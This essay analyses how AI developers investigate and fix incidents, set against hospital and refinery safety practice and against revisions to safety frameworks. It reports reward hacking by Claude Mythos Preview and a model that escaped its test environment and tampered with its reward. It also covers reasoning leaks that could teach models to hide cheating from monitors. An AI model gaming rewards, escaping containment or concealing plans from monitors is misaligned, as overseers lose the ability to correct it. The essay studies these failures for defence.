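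Confidentiality is another argument for letting companies investigate themselves. Complete transcripts can reveal stolen credentials, ways of breaking into computers and valuable training methods. Showing them to a few outsiders under contract limits the danger, but the public then has to take more on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was not an incident inquiry, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they relied on redacted evidence, but readers cannot check that evidence.

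In aviation, airlines and manufacturers lend engineers to the investigating board to help gather the facts, while the board's own staff write the analysis and decide on the probable cause. An AI developer could likewise publish the basic facts within days and leave the explanation to outsiders with a legal right of access. METR also suggests narrower early inquiries for this purpose.

For that to work, the developer would have to preserve evidence from the first day, as crash investigators preserve wreckage. It would need to keep the model, its training records and a copy of the logs that agents cannot alter. OpenAI encrypted its main model after the intrusion, so an investigator with enough authority may still be able to run it.

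## Why fixes fail and incidents recur

After investigators find a cause, someone still has to fix it, and the fix has to last. Hospitals have recorded thousands of recommended fixes, most of a kind that safety engineers expect to fail. AI developers have published much less about their fixes, but Anthropic and xAI have described faults that returned in a slightly different form after a first fix.

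### Strong, medium and weak fixes

The usual way to judge a fix is by its place in the action hierarchy. *RCA2*, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's guide to incident investigation, explains that the hierarchy ranks fixes by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed it for its hospitals in 2001, adapting a scheme that other industries had used for decades to protect workers.

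A strong fix barely depends on memory. For example, a hospital can buy tubing with connectors that won't fit the wrong machine. A medium fix, such as a checklist or a computer alert about clashing drugs, helps people but still depends on them to respond. A weak fix, such as training, a warning or a new policy, tells people to do better.

The precautions that Anthropic asked outside testers to adopt in August 2026 include an example of each.

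| Strength | In a hospital | In a test of an AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Connectors that fit only the right machine | A sealed test environment with no route to the internet |
| Medium | A checklist before surgery | A monitor that alerts a person and ends the run if the agent goes beyond its permitted targets |
| Weak | A reminder to check drips every two hours | A line in the prompt telling the agent not to access the internet |

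Small differences in design can change a fix's grade. IHI rates having two nurses calculate a dose independently as a medium fix, but having one calculate it and the other look over the result as a weak one, presumably because the second nurse tends to see the answer she expects. A reviewer who receives a flagged transcript with a colleague's note of "probably harmless" also sees someone else's answer before forming their own.

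The hierarchy was designed for people and fits AI models less well. Training staff is a weak fix partly because staff forget and leave. Retraining a model changes every copy at once, though the effect is harder to predict. The effect of prompts also varies. In Anthropic's reruns of its 2026 incidents, a direct instruction stopped one model every time, while a reminder to another soon became much less effective. Developers therefore have to test retraining and prompt changes, because the category of a fix is a poor guide to how well it will work.

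### What hospitals recommend

*Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 11 studies covering 2,818 investigations at 171 hospitals. It extracted 4,579 recommendations and sorted them using the hierarchy.

| Strength | Recommendations | Share of all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 223 | 4.9% |
| Medium | 919 | 20.1% |
| Weak | 2,120 | 46.3% |
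| Outside the hierarchy | 1,317 | 28.8% |

Training accounted for 1,257 of the recommendations in the review, more than five times as many as all the strong ones together. The headline figure, that under 7% of recommendations were strong, excludes those that did not fit the hierarchy. Of these, 656 were too vague to classify, such as "provide counseling", and 500 proposed some change to a process or routine. A few of those 500 may have been strong, since simplifying a process counts as a strong fix, but even if all of them were, the strong share would reach only 16%.

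A different grading scale gave a more favourable result. Bos, van der Laan and colleagues (2024), in *Grading recommendations for enhanced patient safety in sentinel event analysis*, examined 442 recommendations from Dutch investigations of serious surgical events. They first discarded 281 that were unclear or didn't explain how they would reduce the risk. Of the remaining 161, 44% received the top grade, which is 16% of the original 442. But when seven experts graded the same 16 recommendations, their agreement was only fair (0.38, where 1 is perfect). The share of strong fixes therefore depends on the scale and on who applies it, but both studies found that most recommendations were not strong.

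Weak findings often lead to weak fixes. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) rated 82% of 760 recommendations in Hong Kong's public hospitals weak and 2% strong. Investigators had attributed 46% of the causes to staff behaviour, and in those cases they generally recommended retraining the person or discussing the incident at a meeting. In one case, a patient received the wrong dose of an antibiotic after unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. The investigators recommended presenting the case at a training forum and a nurses' meeting, which did not change how the three communicated about doses. Kwok and colleagues partly blame a lack of expertise, since the hospital authority had last run central investigation training in 2009.

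Hospitals also tend to recommend many corrective actions at once. *Rates of Serious Surgical Errors in California and Plans to Prevent Recurrence* analysed 129 improvement plans, most of them for objects left inside patients. Those plans averaged 11 actions each, and plans for operations on the wrong patient or body part averaged 16. Of all 129 plans, 92% included monitoring whether staff followed a policy, and 64% included teaching staff about a revised one.

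### Whether incidents come back

*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 investigations at one American teaching hospital between 2001 and 2008. Surgical teams kept leaving sponges and other objects inside patients throughout the period, although the hospital investigated each case. Drug errors and operations on the wrong part of the body also recurred.

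After a sponge was left inside a patient, the investigators wrote that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence". They blamed human error and proposed to re-emphasise the policy at two staff meetings. In almost two thirds of the 302 investigations, the team proposed no change. When teams did propose something, they most often chose training.

Kellogg and colleagues think the events recurred because the fixes were weak. That is plausible, but their study cannot establish it because they did not compare strong fixes with weak ones. A hospital that performs 35,000 operations a year would probably have an occasional retained sponge under any system, and a count of repeats doesn't show how many there would have been without the fixes.

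Very few studies measure recurrence. None of the 11 studies reviewed by Lea and colleagues reported it comprehensively, though most gave preventing recurrence as the purpose of a recommendation. In one study, managers judged that 84% of the fixes they had carried out made things better or much better, but they were assessing changes in their own areas. Lea and colleagues found little direct evidence from hospitals for ranking strong fixes above weak ones, so the ranking rests mainly on engineering reasoning and experience in other industries.

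Recurrence is hard to measure because serious events are rare and staff report only some of them. Suppose a hospital leaves an object inside a patient twice a year on average. Even if the underlying risk never changes, about one year in seven will have no cases, and a safety poster introduced at the start of that year would appear to have worked.

To avoid relying on luck, IHI recommends that every fix have a named person responsible for it, a date and at least one measure. A process measure checks whether people carried out the change, and an outcome measure checks whether it helped. If a hospital wants staff to use more hand gel, it might watch 100 patient encounters, expect staff to use gel in 95 of them, and then look for a 20% fall in infections. A hospital has to wait for patients to arrive, but the company with the stray agent could measure outcomes much faster by giving an agent the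 same task a thousand times in a day.

### Why weak fixes win

Lack of training explains some weak fixes, but many managers know what a thorough fix would involve and still choose a quick one. Repenning and Sterman (2001) explain why in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. They did more than a dozen case studies of companies' efforts to improve how they worked, in industries from cars to semiconductors, and most of those efforts achieved little.

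A team's output depends on how many hours it works and how much it produces per hour, which Repenning and Sterman call its capability. A team that falls behind can work longer or improve its methods. Improvement takes months to raise output and uses up hours in the meantime, so the team works longer. When it has no more hours to add, it skips maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises, because machines rarely break down soon after a missed service. By the time they start to fail, the team is further behind and has even less time for improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

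The same thing can happen to a team that fixes incidents. Let N be the number of new cases a week, h the hours each fix takes, and r the recurrence rate, the share of fixes that fail so that the case comes back. The team has to fix the returning cases again, and some of those repairs fail too. The number of cases it handles each week therefore settles at N + Nr + Nr² + …, which equals N / (1 − r), and

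hours per week = N × h / (1 − r)

Suppose there are 100 new cases a week, and a case comes back whenever its fix fails. A one-hour fix that fails 90% of the time requires 100 × 1 / 0.1 = 1,000 hours of work a week. A five-hour fix that fails 5% of the time requires 100 × 5 / 0.95, or about 526 hours, which is roughly half as much.

It doesn't look that way at first. If every failed fix comes back the following week, the hours grow like this:

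| Week | One-hour fix | Five-hour fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 500 |
| 4 | 344 | 526 |
| 8 | 570 | 526 |
| 26 | 935 | 526 |
| Long run | 1,000 | 526 |

The quick fix takes fewer hours per week until week 8, and its running total stays lower until week 16. A manager who reviews the budget after one quarter would find that quick fixes had saved more than 500 hours.

By the time the harm from quick fixes is obvious, changing course is painful. A team with 1,000 hours a week that has settled into quick fixes handles 1,000 cases a week. If it switches to five-hour fixes, it can handle only 200 cases in the first week, leaving 800 waiting. The queue then shrinks by about 90 cases a week, so the team needs roughly ten weeks to catch up. Senior managers would see hundreds of open incidents where there used to be none, and might well conclude that the new method had failed. Repenning and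 Sterman saw companies abandon improvement programmes for this reason, then try others that failed in the same way.

Quick fixes are sometimes the right choice. With these figures, the one-hour fix takes less labour if it fails less than 81% of the time. But the formula counts only staff hours, and each failure is also another incident. In the long run, the quick fix produces 900 repeat incidents a week, compared with about five for the thorough one.

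Managers may also misread the effects of pressure. Suppose a manager pushes a team to work six more hours per person each week. People find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping improvement work. The manager sees only the six extra hours and concludes that the staff had been slacking, so when output falls months later, the manager applies more pressure. Companies in this position also tend to promote people who rescue failing projects. Senior managers hear about the engineer who restores a deleted database at three in the morning, but not about a colleague who removed the password before anything happened.

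Repenning and Sterman first developed the model from two improvement programmes at one carmaker, and their simulations illustrate the theory but don't test it. They mainly studied production and product development, so applying their ideas to safety incidents is an extrapolation. The arithmetic of recurring cases holds in either setting, but a company would have to measure its own failure rates to find out which fix is cheaper.

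### When the queue gets out of control

A team that keeps up in an average week can still collapse after a bad one. Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, built a mathematical model of a crew facing a stream of ordinary interruptions that it knows how to handle. Unresolved interruptions pile up and cause stress. A little stress makes people work faster, but too much makes them slower and more prone to error. The backlog then grows, which adds to the stress.

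In one simulation, the rate of interruptions rose by 100% for a minute and the crew recovered. In another, it rose by 120% for a minute, and the crew sped up at first but then collapsed, even though the rate had returned to normal. The tipping point, which lay between these two surges, falls as a crew gets busier, so a crew near its limit can collapse after a surge that a rested crew would hardly notice. Uneven arrivals also make collapse more likely. In two other simulations with the same average rate, the crew avoided collapse only when the rate varied less.

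Rudolph and Repenning based the model partly on the 1977 collision of two airliners on a runway in Tenerife, which killed 583 people. The crew that took off without clearance had dealt with a diversion, a limit on its duty hours, drifting cloud, a narrow runway and garbled radio messages, each of which an experienced crew could handle.

The model depends on the disputed Yerkes-Dodson law, which comes from experiments that gave electric shocks to mice in a maze. Rudolph and Repenning acknowledge the dispute but argue that the law holds when people have minutes or hours to act. Studies of stress over weeks or months often don't support it, and an incident queue usually builds up over weeks.

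Even without stress, however, a slow queue can grow out of control if people respond to overload with quicker, less thorough fixes. Suppose a team has 600 hours a week and uses the five-hour fix. It can handle 100 new cases a week, which take 526 hours, but not 120, which take 632. Switching to one-hour fixes would reduce the workload at first, but it would eventually climb to 1,200 hours a week, twice what the team has. To recover, the team would have to add staff, accept a long backlog or stop new cases from arriving. Anthropic chose the last option in April 2026 for the queue of training environments that its staff had to check.

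### How Claude's reasoning reached the graders

One of the faults behind that decision leaked the chain of thought to graders, which developers try to prevent. A model's training score often comes from a grader, which may be another AI model. If a model writes that it plans to fake a test result and the grader marks it down, the model may learn not to fake results, or it may learn only to leave such plans out of its reasoning. Monitors that read its reasoning would then miss the cheating.

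Anthropic has exposed its models' reasoning in this way at least three times. The first case involved Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, and seems to have happened because the company had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid the practice. Later, a technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Claude Opus 4.6's training episodes (each a single attempt at a task), mostly near the end of training. Anthropic noticed and disclosed the error.

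In spring 2026 Anthropic reported a separate, far larger technical error, which had exposed the model's reasoning to graders in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the larger leak had already occurred in Opus 4.6 when Anthropic reported the smaller one in that model. Anthropic had repaired the fault it knew about but had apparently not searched for other ways reasoning could reach a grader.

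Two researchers at Redwood Research criticised the company for this. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* repeats their central argument that Anthropic's safety assessments "will become untrustworthy" if it cannot make sure that training goes to plan, and that such errors will become more likely as developers hand more of the work to AI. The two researchers estimated that someone could have noticed the larger leak in a few hours, and that building a process to catch such faults before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

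The first estimate is reasonable. If 8% of the grader's inputs contained reasoning, a person who knew what to look for and read 100 inputs drawn at random from all of them would almost certainly have found at least one case (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 99.98%). The same check would have had only about a 1% chance of catching the smaller leak. An automated test that altered only the reasoning in a transcript and checked whether the score changed would work better for that leak.

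The critics praised Anthropic for reporting the errors openly. They accepted that its case that its models were safe hadn't relied much on the chain of thought, so they did not think the leaks were typical of how carefully it handled the safety work it considered most important. They also did not think these accidents were the main reason Claude's written reasoning reveals less than that of OpenAI's models.

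How much harm the larger leak did is also uncertain. The leak affected tasks such as operating a computer through its screen, office work and some science problems. In response to the criticism, one commenter argued that the score for such tasks should depend only on whether the model completed them, so the reasoning would have been irrelevant to the grading. But if a grader also judges how a model behaves, it could easily penalise a stated plan to cheat.

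OpenAI has made the same kind of mistake. It built a system to detect when a model's reasoning reached a grader, ran it on past training, and found that several recent models were affected. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes. When OpenAI looked for damage, it found that access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the grader's scores, and that a standard measure of how much a monitor can learn from the model's reasoning stayed fairly constant.

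Redwood Research's reviewer judged that these results removed about 80% of the extra concern. The remaining concern is about rare cases. If the model mentioned a desire for power in one of every 1,000 affected episodes, and the grader lowered its score only in such episodes, OpenAI's tests would probably miss the effect, but the training was so extensive that the model might still learn not to mention it. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed this sort of evidence at perhaps 3%.

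OpenAI's detector is a better fix than repairing a single leak because it looks for the whole class of fault and doesn't depend on an engineer remembering the rule. But closing a leak does not undo what a model has already learned. Developers train new models partly on the output of older ones, so a model that has learned to hide things could pass the habit to its successor even after the leak is closed.

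### Anthropic's April freeze

The leak was part of a larger backlog. Anthropic later explained that, by spring 2026, its staff were producing training environments faster than they could vet them. An automated review flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide on each flag, and staff could not remove or repair faults as quickly as new ones arrived.

Anthropic already had reason to worry about these faults. In February it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview and gone back to an earlier copy because the model had begun to game its rewards. The model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code even when the task mentioned no reviewer, and it piled up caveats to win a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic also changed the environments involved. This corrected that model, but checks on new environments were still falling behind.

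In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and put those back only after someone had fixed them. The teams that had built the environments used the time to test and repair them, while other staff rebuilt the underlying software and the review process.

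The hospital hierarchy gives a rough way of grading the main changes.

| Change | Strength | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A common specification for rewards and environments, with technical safeguards against leaking reasoning | Strong, if software enforces it | An engineer no longer has to remember the rule |
| Fresh certification of every repaired environment before training | Medium | It creates a barrier, but one that relies on the reviewer's judgement |
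| Stricter criteria for dismissing a flag, still in progress in August | Weak | It asks reviewers to be more careful |

The weakest of these fixes is for reviewers wrongly dismissing flags, which Anthropic knows kept flawed environments in training for longer than necessary. Anthropic also hopes to make the automated flags more precise. That would help more, because reviewers have less reason to dismiss flags that are usually right.

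Other flawed environments got through the April rebuild without being flagged. Anthropic suspects that these remaining flaws contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July. After those incidents, it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks to add another classifier, and some of those environments were still waiting for manual review at the end of August.

To find out what effect the flawed environments could have, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. Several of the company's released models went through the same cybersecurity simulations and did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that bad environments can produce dangerous behaviour, and so that removing them is worthwhile. It is weaker evidence of how much the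 freeze achieved, because the model's training contained a much higher concentration of known faults than a normal training run would.

The freeze still differs from the usual response to a backlog. Managers in the companies that Repenning and Sterman studied rarely gave up output to make time for repairs, whereas Anthropic gave up a month of changes to its training environments. In a parallel effort that spring, it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new product features and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its old work. Anthropic's account doesn't give the number of flawed environments that entered training before and after the freeze, so an outsider can't judge whether these measures lowered the recurrence rate.

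### xAI's fixes for Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has had a more public series of failures with its chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X. Several of them involved the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any conversation begins.

| Failure | What xAI did or promised | What went wrong next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025: the system prompt told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | Reversed the change, which it said an employee had made without approval | In May someone made another unauthorised change |
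| May 2025: Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Promised to stop staff changing the prompt without review, publish its prompts and have a team monitor answers around the clock | In July an update brought old instructions back into use |
| July 2025: Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks | Removed the old code and restructured the system | From late December users found that Grok would undress people in photographs |
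| January 2026: Grok produced sexualised images of real women and some children | Limited image generation on X to paying users, then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes | Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised images in later tests |

The February and May failures are the clearest case of recurrence. Both times, according to xAI, someone changed the system prompt without permission. Reversing the first change removed the bad instruction but left staff able to add another. By May, xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but it said the person responsible had bypassed it. A rule that staff can bypass is a weak fix, but it becomes a strong one if the software refuses any change that a second person hasn't approved.

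Even a strong version of that fix might not have prevented the July failure. xAI blamed an update to the code around the model. The update told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people. xAI's explanation doesn't suggest that anyone bypassed a review this time. A reviewer can approve a bad instruction, and checking who wrote it doesn't show how the model will respond. Testing the new version on a few hundred hostile posts before release would have checked its responses more directly.

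The monitoring team that xAI had promised in May should have limited the damage in July, but xAI said the faulty instructions were active for 16 hours. Publishing the prompts was more useful because outsiders could look for the lines that might have caused the trouble, though only after xAI had put the instructions into use.

The image scandal suggests that xAI was fixing each fault separately without asking what malicious users might do with Grok's next feature. It doesn't prove that the July repair failed, because it was a different kind of failure. Charging for image generation was a poor first response. Fewer people could make such pictures on X, and those who did were easier to trace, but paying users could still make them.

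This may not mean that xAI learns less than Anthropic does. Grok's worst answers appear in public within minutes, whereas the public learned of the leaks in Anthropic's training only because Anthropic reported them. A fairer comparison would use each company's own record of repeat incidents, but neither has published one.

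## When revising a safety rule is improvement and when it is drift

When everyday practice breaks a rule, a company can change the practice or change the rule. Sometimes the rule is the problem. If a company bars its AI agents from every system that holds customer data, they can't do much useful work, and staff who keep granting exceptions may stop taking the rule seriously. But once the company relaxes the rule, what used to count as a breach no longer does. An auditor can't tell from a recent policy update alone whether the company has learned something or drifted.

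### What management standards require

Management standards make revision compulsory. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines continual improvement as recurring activity to enhance performance, and its management standards generally follow the plan-do-check-act cycle. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies this cycle to organisations that develop or use AI. The organisation plans by assessing its risks, setting objectives and choosing controls. It puts the controls into practice and checks them through measurements, internal audits and senior management reviews. Then it corrects what failed and adjusts the system.

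The company with the stray agent could set a target of no unapproved access to customer data, restrict its agents' passwords, count breaches every month and tighten the restrictions if the count did not fall.

An outside auditor can certify that a company meets the standard. The auditor reads documents, interviews staff and samples records to check whether the company has the required processes and follows them. The standard doesn't set a maximum level of risk, and the company chooses its own objectives. Two companies could therefore hold the same certificate even if one company's agents are much more dangerous than the other's.

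### Do certified workplaces have fewer accidents?

ISO/IEC 42001 is recent, so the best evidence on whether such management systems reduce harm comes from workplace safety. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied OHSAS 18001, the basis for ISO 45001. They combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for American workplaces, matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones, and compared how injuries changed in each group (difference-in-differences).

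Suppose that injuries at certified sites fall from 10 a year to 6, while those at matched sites fall from 10 to 7.5. If the certified sites had followed the same trend as the matched sites, they would also have ended at 7.5, so the estimated effect of certification is a 20% reduction (from 7.5 to 6). In the study, the estimated reduction was 20% for all injuries and illnesses, and 24% for cases serious enough to move someone to other work or restrict their duties. Certified sites already tended to be safer before certification.

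BSI, which sells certification, puts the sample at roughly 300 certified establishments and overstates the evidence by calling the benefit conclusively proven. Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. A new manager who cares about safety might seek a certificate and also replace worn-out machines, and researchers using matching would attribute the benefit of the new machines to the certificate.

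A larger Danish study, *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024), found no such effect when it compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 others. The risk of a severe accident was 14% lower at the certified workplaces two years before certification and 15% lower three years after. Either safer workplaces seek certificates, or workplaces improve while preparing for the audit. In the second case the standard does help, but a study that counts the preparation as part of the period before certification will miss the improvement.

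Results from Canada depend on the industry. Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program*, followed 1,680 participating firms in Ontario. Excluding COVID-19 claims, lost-time injuries fell by about 10% relative to similar firms. The reduction was 19% in manufacturing, with no clear effect in construction or healthcare. An earlier study by Macpherson and others of a different Ontario certificate found the opposite pattern, with a 28% reduction concentrated in construction and absent elsewhere. Each programme may have suited a particular kind of work, but subgroup results also vary a good deal by chance.

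In *The consequences of ISO 45001*, Joo and Baek (2023) found no significant difference in injuries or deaths between certified and uncertified workplaces in Korea. They note that certification doesn't require a workplace to achieve any particular safety results. The Danish study *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts* reports that most certified firms do more about safety than others, but a small group has plenty of procedures and little actual prevention.

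Management systems probably prevent some ordinary injuries in some industries. But these studies count workplace injuries and accidents, most of which harm one person at a time, so we can't use them to judge whether a certified plant is less likely to explode.

### Texas City: the wrong measure improved

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for over three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

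Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had reported their "best ever" injury rate to a visiting BP executive. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found that other measures had been getting worse. Between 2002 and 2004, the number of leaks from equipment rose from 399 to 607 a year. Three workers died in accidents in 2004, and a fire did $30 million of damage. BP's injury rate counted each death as one more injury.

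Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials and energy inside the equipment. A campaign about handrails and seat belts can reduce injuries without making an explosion any less likely. If the yearly chance of an explosion rises from one in 50 to one in ten, there will still be no explosion in nine years out of ten, and the injury rate in those years will not reflect the added risk.

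BP had a working improvement loop. Its Texas City refinery set goals, audited itself, surveyed its staff and wrote action plans. In March 2004 BP's internal auditors reviewed safety audits from 35 business units and found poor management systems, a weak grasp of major hazards and widespread tolerance of rule-breaking. BP's head of refining responded by focusing on whether individual workers followed rules such as those on lifting and working at heights. Managers at Texas City increased discipline for people who broke the rules. The audits had found much of the problem, but the response addressed the part that affected the injury rate.

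In July the refinery sent the same executive a document saying it would "rely wherever possible on more people-dependent and operational controls" instead of new hardware. It acknowledged that this saved capital and could increase risk. The managers had knowingly chosen weaker fixes, as ranked by the hospital hierarchy.

Managers had also removed process safety from the bonus formula, which until 2003 included the share of process safety tasks that staff completed on time. After the change, that share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. Dangerous operation had become routine. In more than three quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, liquid had risen above the range of the gauge, and operators did not report it.

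The refinery's 2005 business plan warned that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months. Workers told consultants that managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophe. BP's senior refining executives considered stepping in but, according to one of them, held back because injury rates had improved.

A panel chaired by James Baker then examined all five of BP's American refineries and concluded that BP, like other companies, had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). BP's audits mainly checked whether the legally required management systems were in place, not whether those systems made the refineries safer, and certification has the same limitation.

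The CSB blamed cost-cutting and production pressure from senior executives, much as Rasmussen's model would predict, but the panel lacked the evidence to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to save costs, and its terms of reference barred it from assigning blame. The panel found that serious deviations from safe practice were tolerated at every refinery it visited. Only one had suffered an explosion on this scale, so such weaknesses can last for years without a catastrophe. CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025) describes a later fatal release and fire at Toledo, another of the five refineries.

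An AI developer could repeat BP's mistake by tracking how often its chatbot gives a harmful answer. Such answers are common enough to count, and better training can reduce them even as the company gives its agents more access and less supervision. A closer equivalent to BP's leaks would be the number of times an agent gets past a boundary, whether or not harm follows. The CSB also recommends leading indicators, which show whether safeguards are working before anything goes wrong. A developer could use the share of agent activity it monitors, or the number of overdue fixes.

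### Four changes to developers' rules

BP at least faced outside regulation of process safety. AI developers' safety frameworks are largely voluntary, and, as Barkett and colleagues stress, the companies that must follow them also write them. The table shows four revisions to these frameworks, mainly from Anthropic's public log (2026) and OpenAI's announcement of its updated framework.

| Revision | Old rule | New rule | Stated reason |
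| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Test models every three months | Test them every six months | To avoid rushed, lower-quality tests |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No clause about rivals' safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | To respond to changes among leading developers |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard excludes only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It also excludes other sophisticated insiders | Described as a minor revision |
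| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause training if safeguards are not ready | Stricter safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't promise to follow alone | One company's pause could leave less careful rivals in the lead |

Before making any adjustment under its new clause, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reports that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Critics also objected that tests of whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, previously mandatory, became voluntary in the same update.

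The revision of February 2026 caused the most anger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. ("RSP" stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, the name of Anthropic's framework.)

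Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as keeping what had worked and improving the rest. But according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. One participant in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic's staff saying in conversations that the policy might change as they learned more, but never that it depended on what other companies did.

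### How to tell improvement from drift

The timing of a change is the easiest thing to check. If a company revises a rule long before the rule could stop anything, nobody gains much from the change and the reasons are probably sincere. A company that relaxes a rule just as the rule is about to block a release has a strong motive to find reasons to justify the change. The reasons may still be good, since people often discover a rule's flaws when they first try to follow it.

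A useful next question is what the company learned. A new experiment or an actual incident is better evidence than a forecast, and safety evidence is a better reason to relax a rule than a competitor's behaviour. Barkett and colleagues propose a similar distinction.

Approval matters because the people who want to go ahead should not be the only ones deciding whether the rule still applies. Recording a breach of the old rule also gives outsiders something to judge, which they lose if the company changes the rule before breaking it.

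| Revision | Before or after the rule began to bind? | Evidence offered | Breach recorded? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test interval, October 2024 | After | Experience from a round of testing | Yes, three days late |
| Clause about rivals, April 2025 | Before any rival had triggered it | A possible future event | No |
| Insiders, May 2025 | Eight days before the standard first took effect | None in the public summary | No |
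| Pause, February 2026 | Before, but with an important threshold getting close | A forecast about rivals | No |

All four do badly on approval, because no regulator or other outside body had to agree. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. These new powers don't cover changes to the rules.

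The October 2024 revision does best overall, because Anthropic published its own shortfalls. For example, it finished one set of tests three days late and judged that the extra time had improved them. The stakes were low and the explanation is plausible. But Anthropic listed four shortfalls, and for three of them its remedy included changing or clarifying the policy. It relied entirely on changing its practice only for the fourth, which was that tests had left out some basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities. One lesson Anthropic drew was that its policies needed more flexibility, and a company that drew this lesson every time would never be in breach for long.

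A rule that requires new tests every few months can also loosen without anyone revising it if AI progress speeds up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which the effective scale of AI training grows ninefold in a year, or threefold in six months. If the rate of progress doubles, the scale grows 81-fold in a year and ninefold in six months. A rule that requires new tests after a set increase in capability or computing power avoids this problem.

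The May 2025 change is the hardest to defend on timing. It narrowed the list of people Anthropic's security had to stop from stealing a model, and eight days later the company announced it had put that security standard into effect for the first time. NASA similarly waived its backup requirement for the booster seals less than a week before a launch. A kinder reading is that Anthropic's engineers learned while preparing that they could not reliably stop a skilled employee, and that admitting this was better than claiming to meet the old standard. Even so, the company could have kept the standard and reported that it fell short.

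OpenAI's clause partly meets these tests because in it OpenAI promises evidence and a public record before any adjustment. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether each condition is met. The condition about overall risk is also easy to meet once a rival has released a dangerous system, because a second one may add little risk. A third company could then make the same argument by pointing to the first two.

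### Should a rule depend on rivals?

Anthropic has a serious argument for dropping the pause. If one careful developer stops while others carry on, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. On this view, keeping the old rule could have made the world more dangerous.

Whether that is right depends on how rivals would react to a pause. A pause might shame them into caution, prompt governments to act, or let rivals take customers. Nobody has good evidence on this, because no leading developer has stopped under such a rule. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Some commitments in its new policy apply if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. But if every company waits for that confidence, none has to act first.

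The change also came when the old rules were getting harder to satisfy. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that a model had crossed it. In its favour, the company had already agreed to report on the sabotage risk from such models without waiting for one to cross the threshold. The new version also added regular risk reports and outside reviews. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

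An outsider could check for drift by comparing the newest version of a rule with the original, since each revision may look small on its own. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety rules between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Not all of its changes since 2023 loosened the rules. In March 2025, for instance, it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. A company could also promise that a relaxed rule will apply only to its next model, not to the one it is assessing. This would remove much of the temptation to relax a limit just before reaching it.

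### When a limit becomes a report

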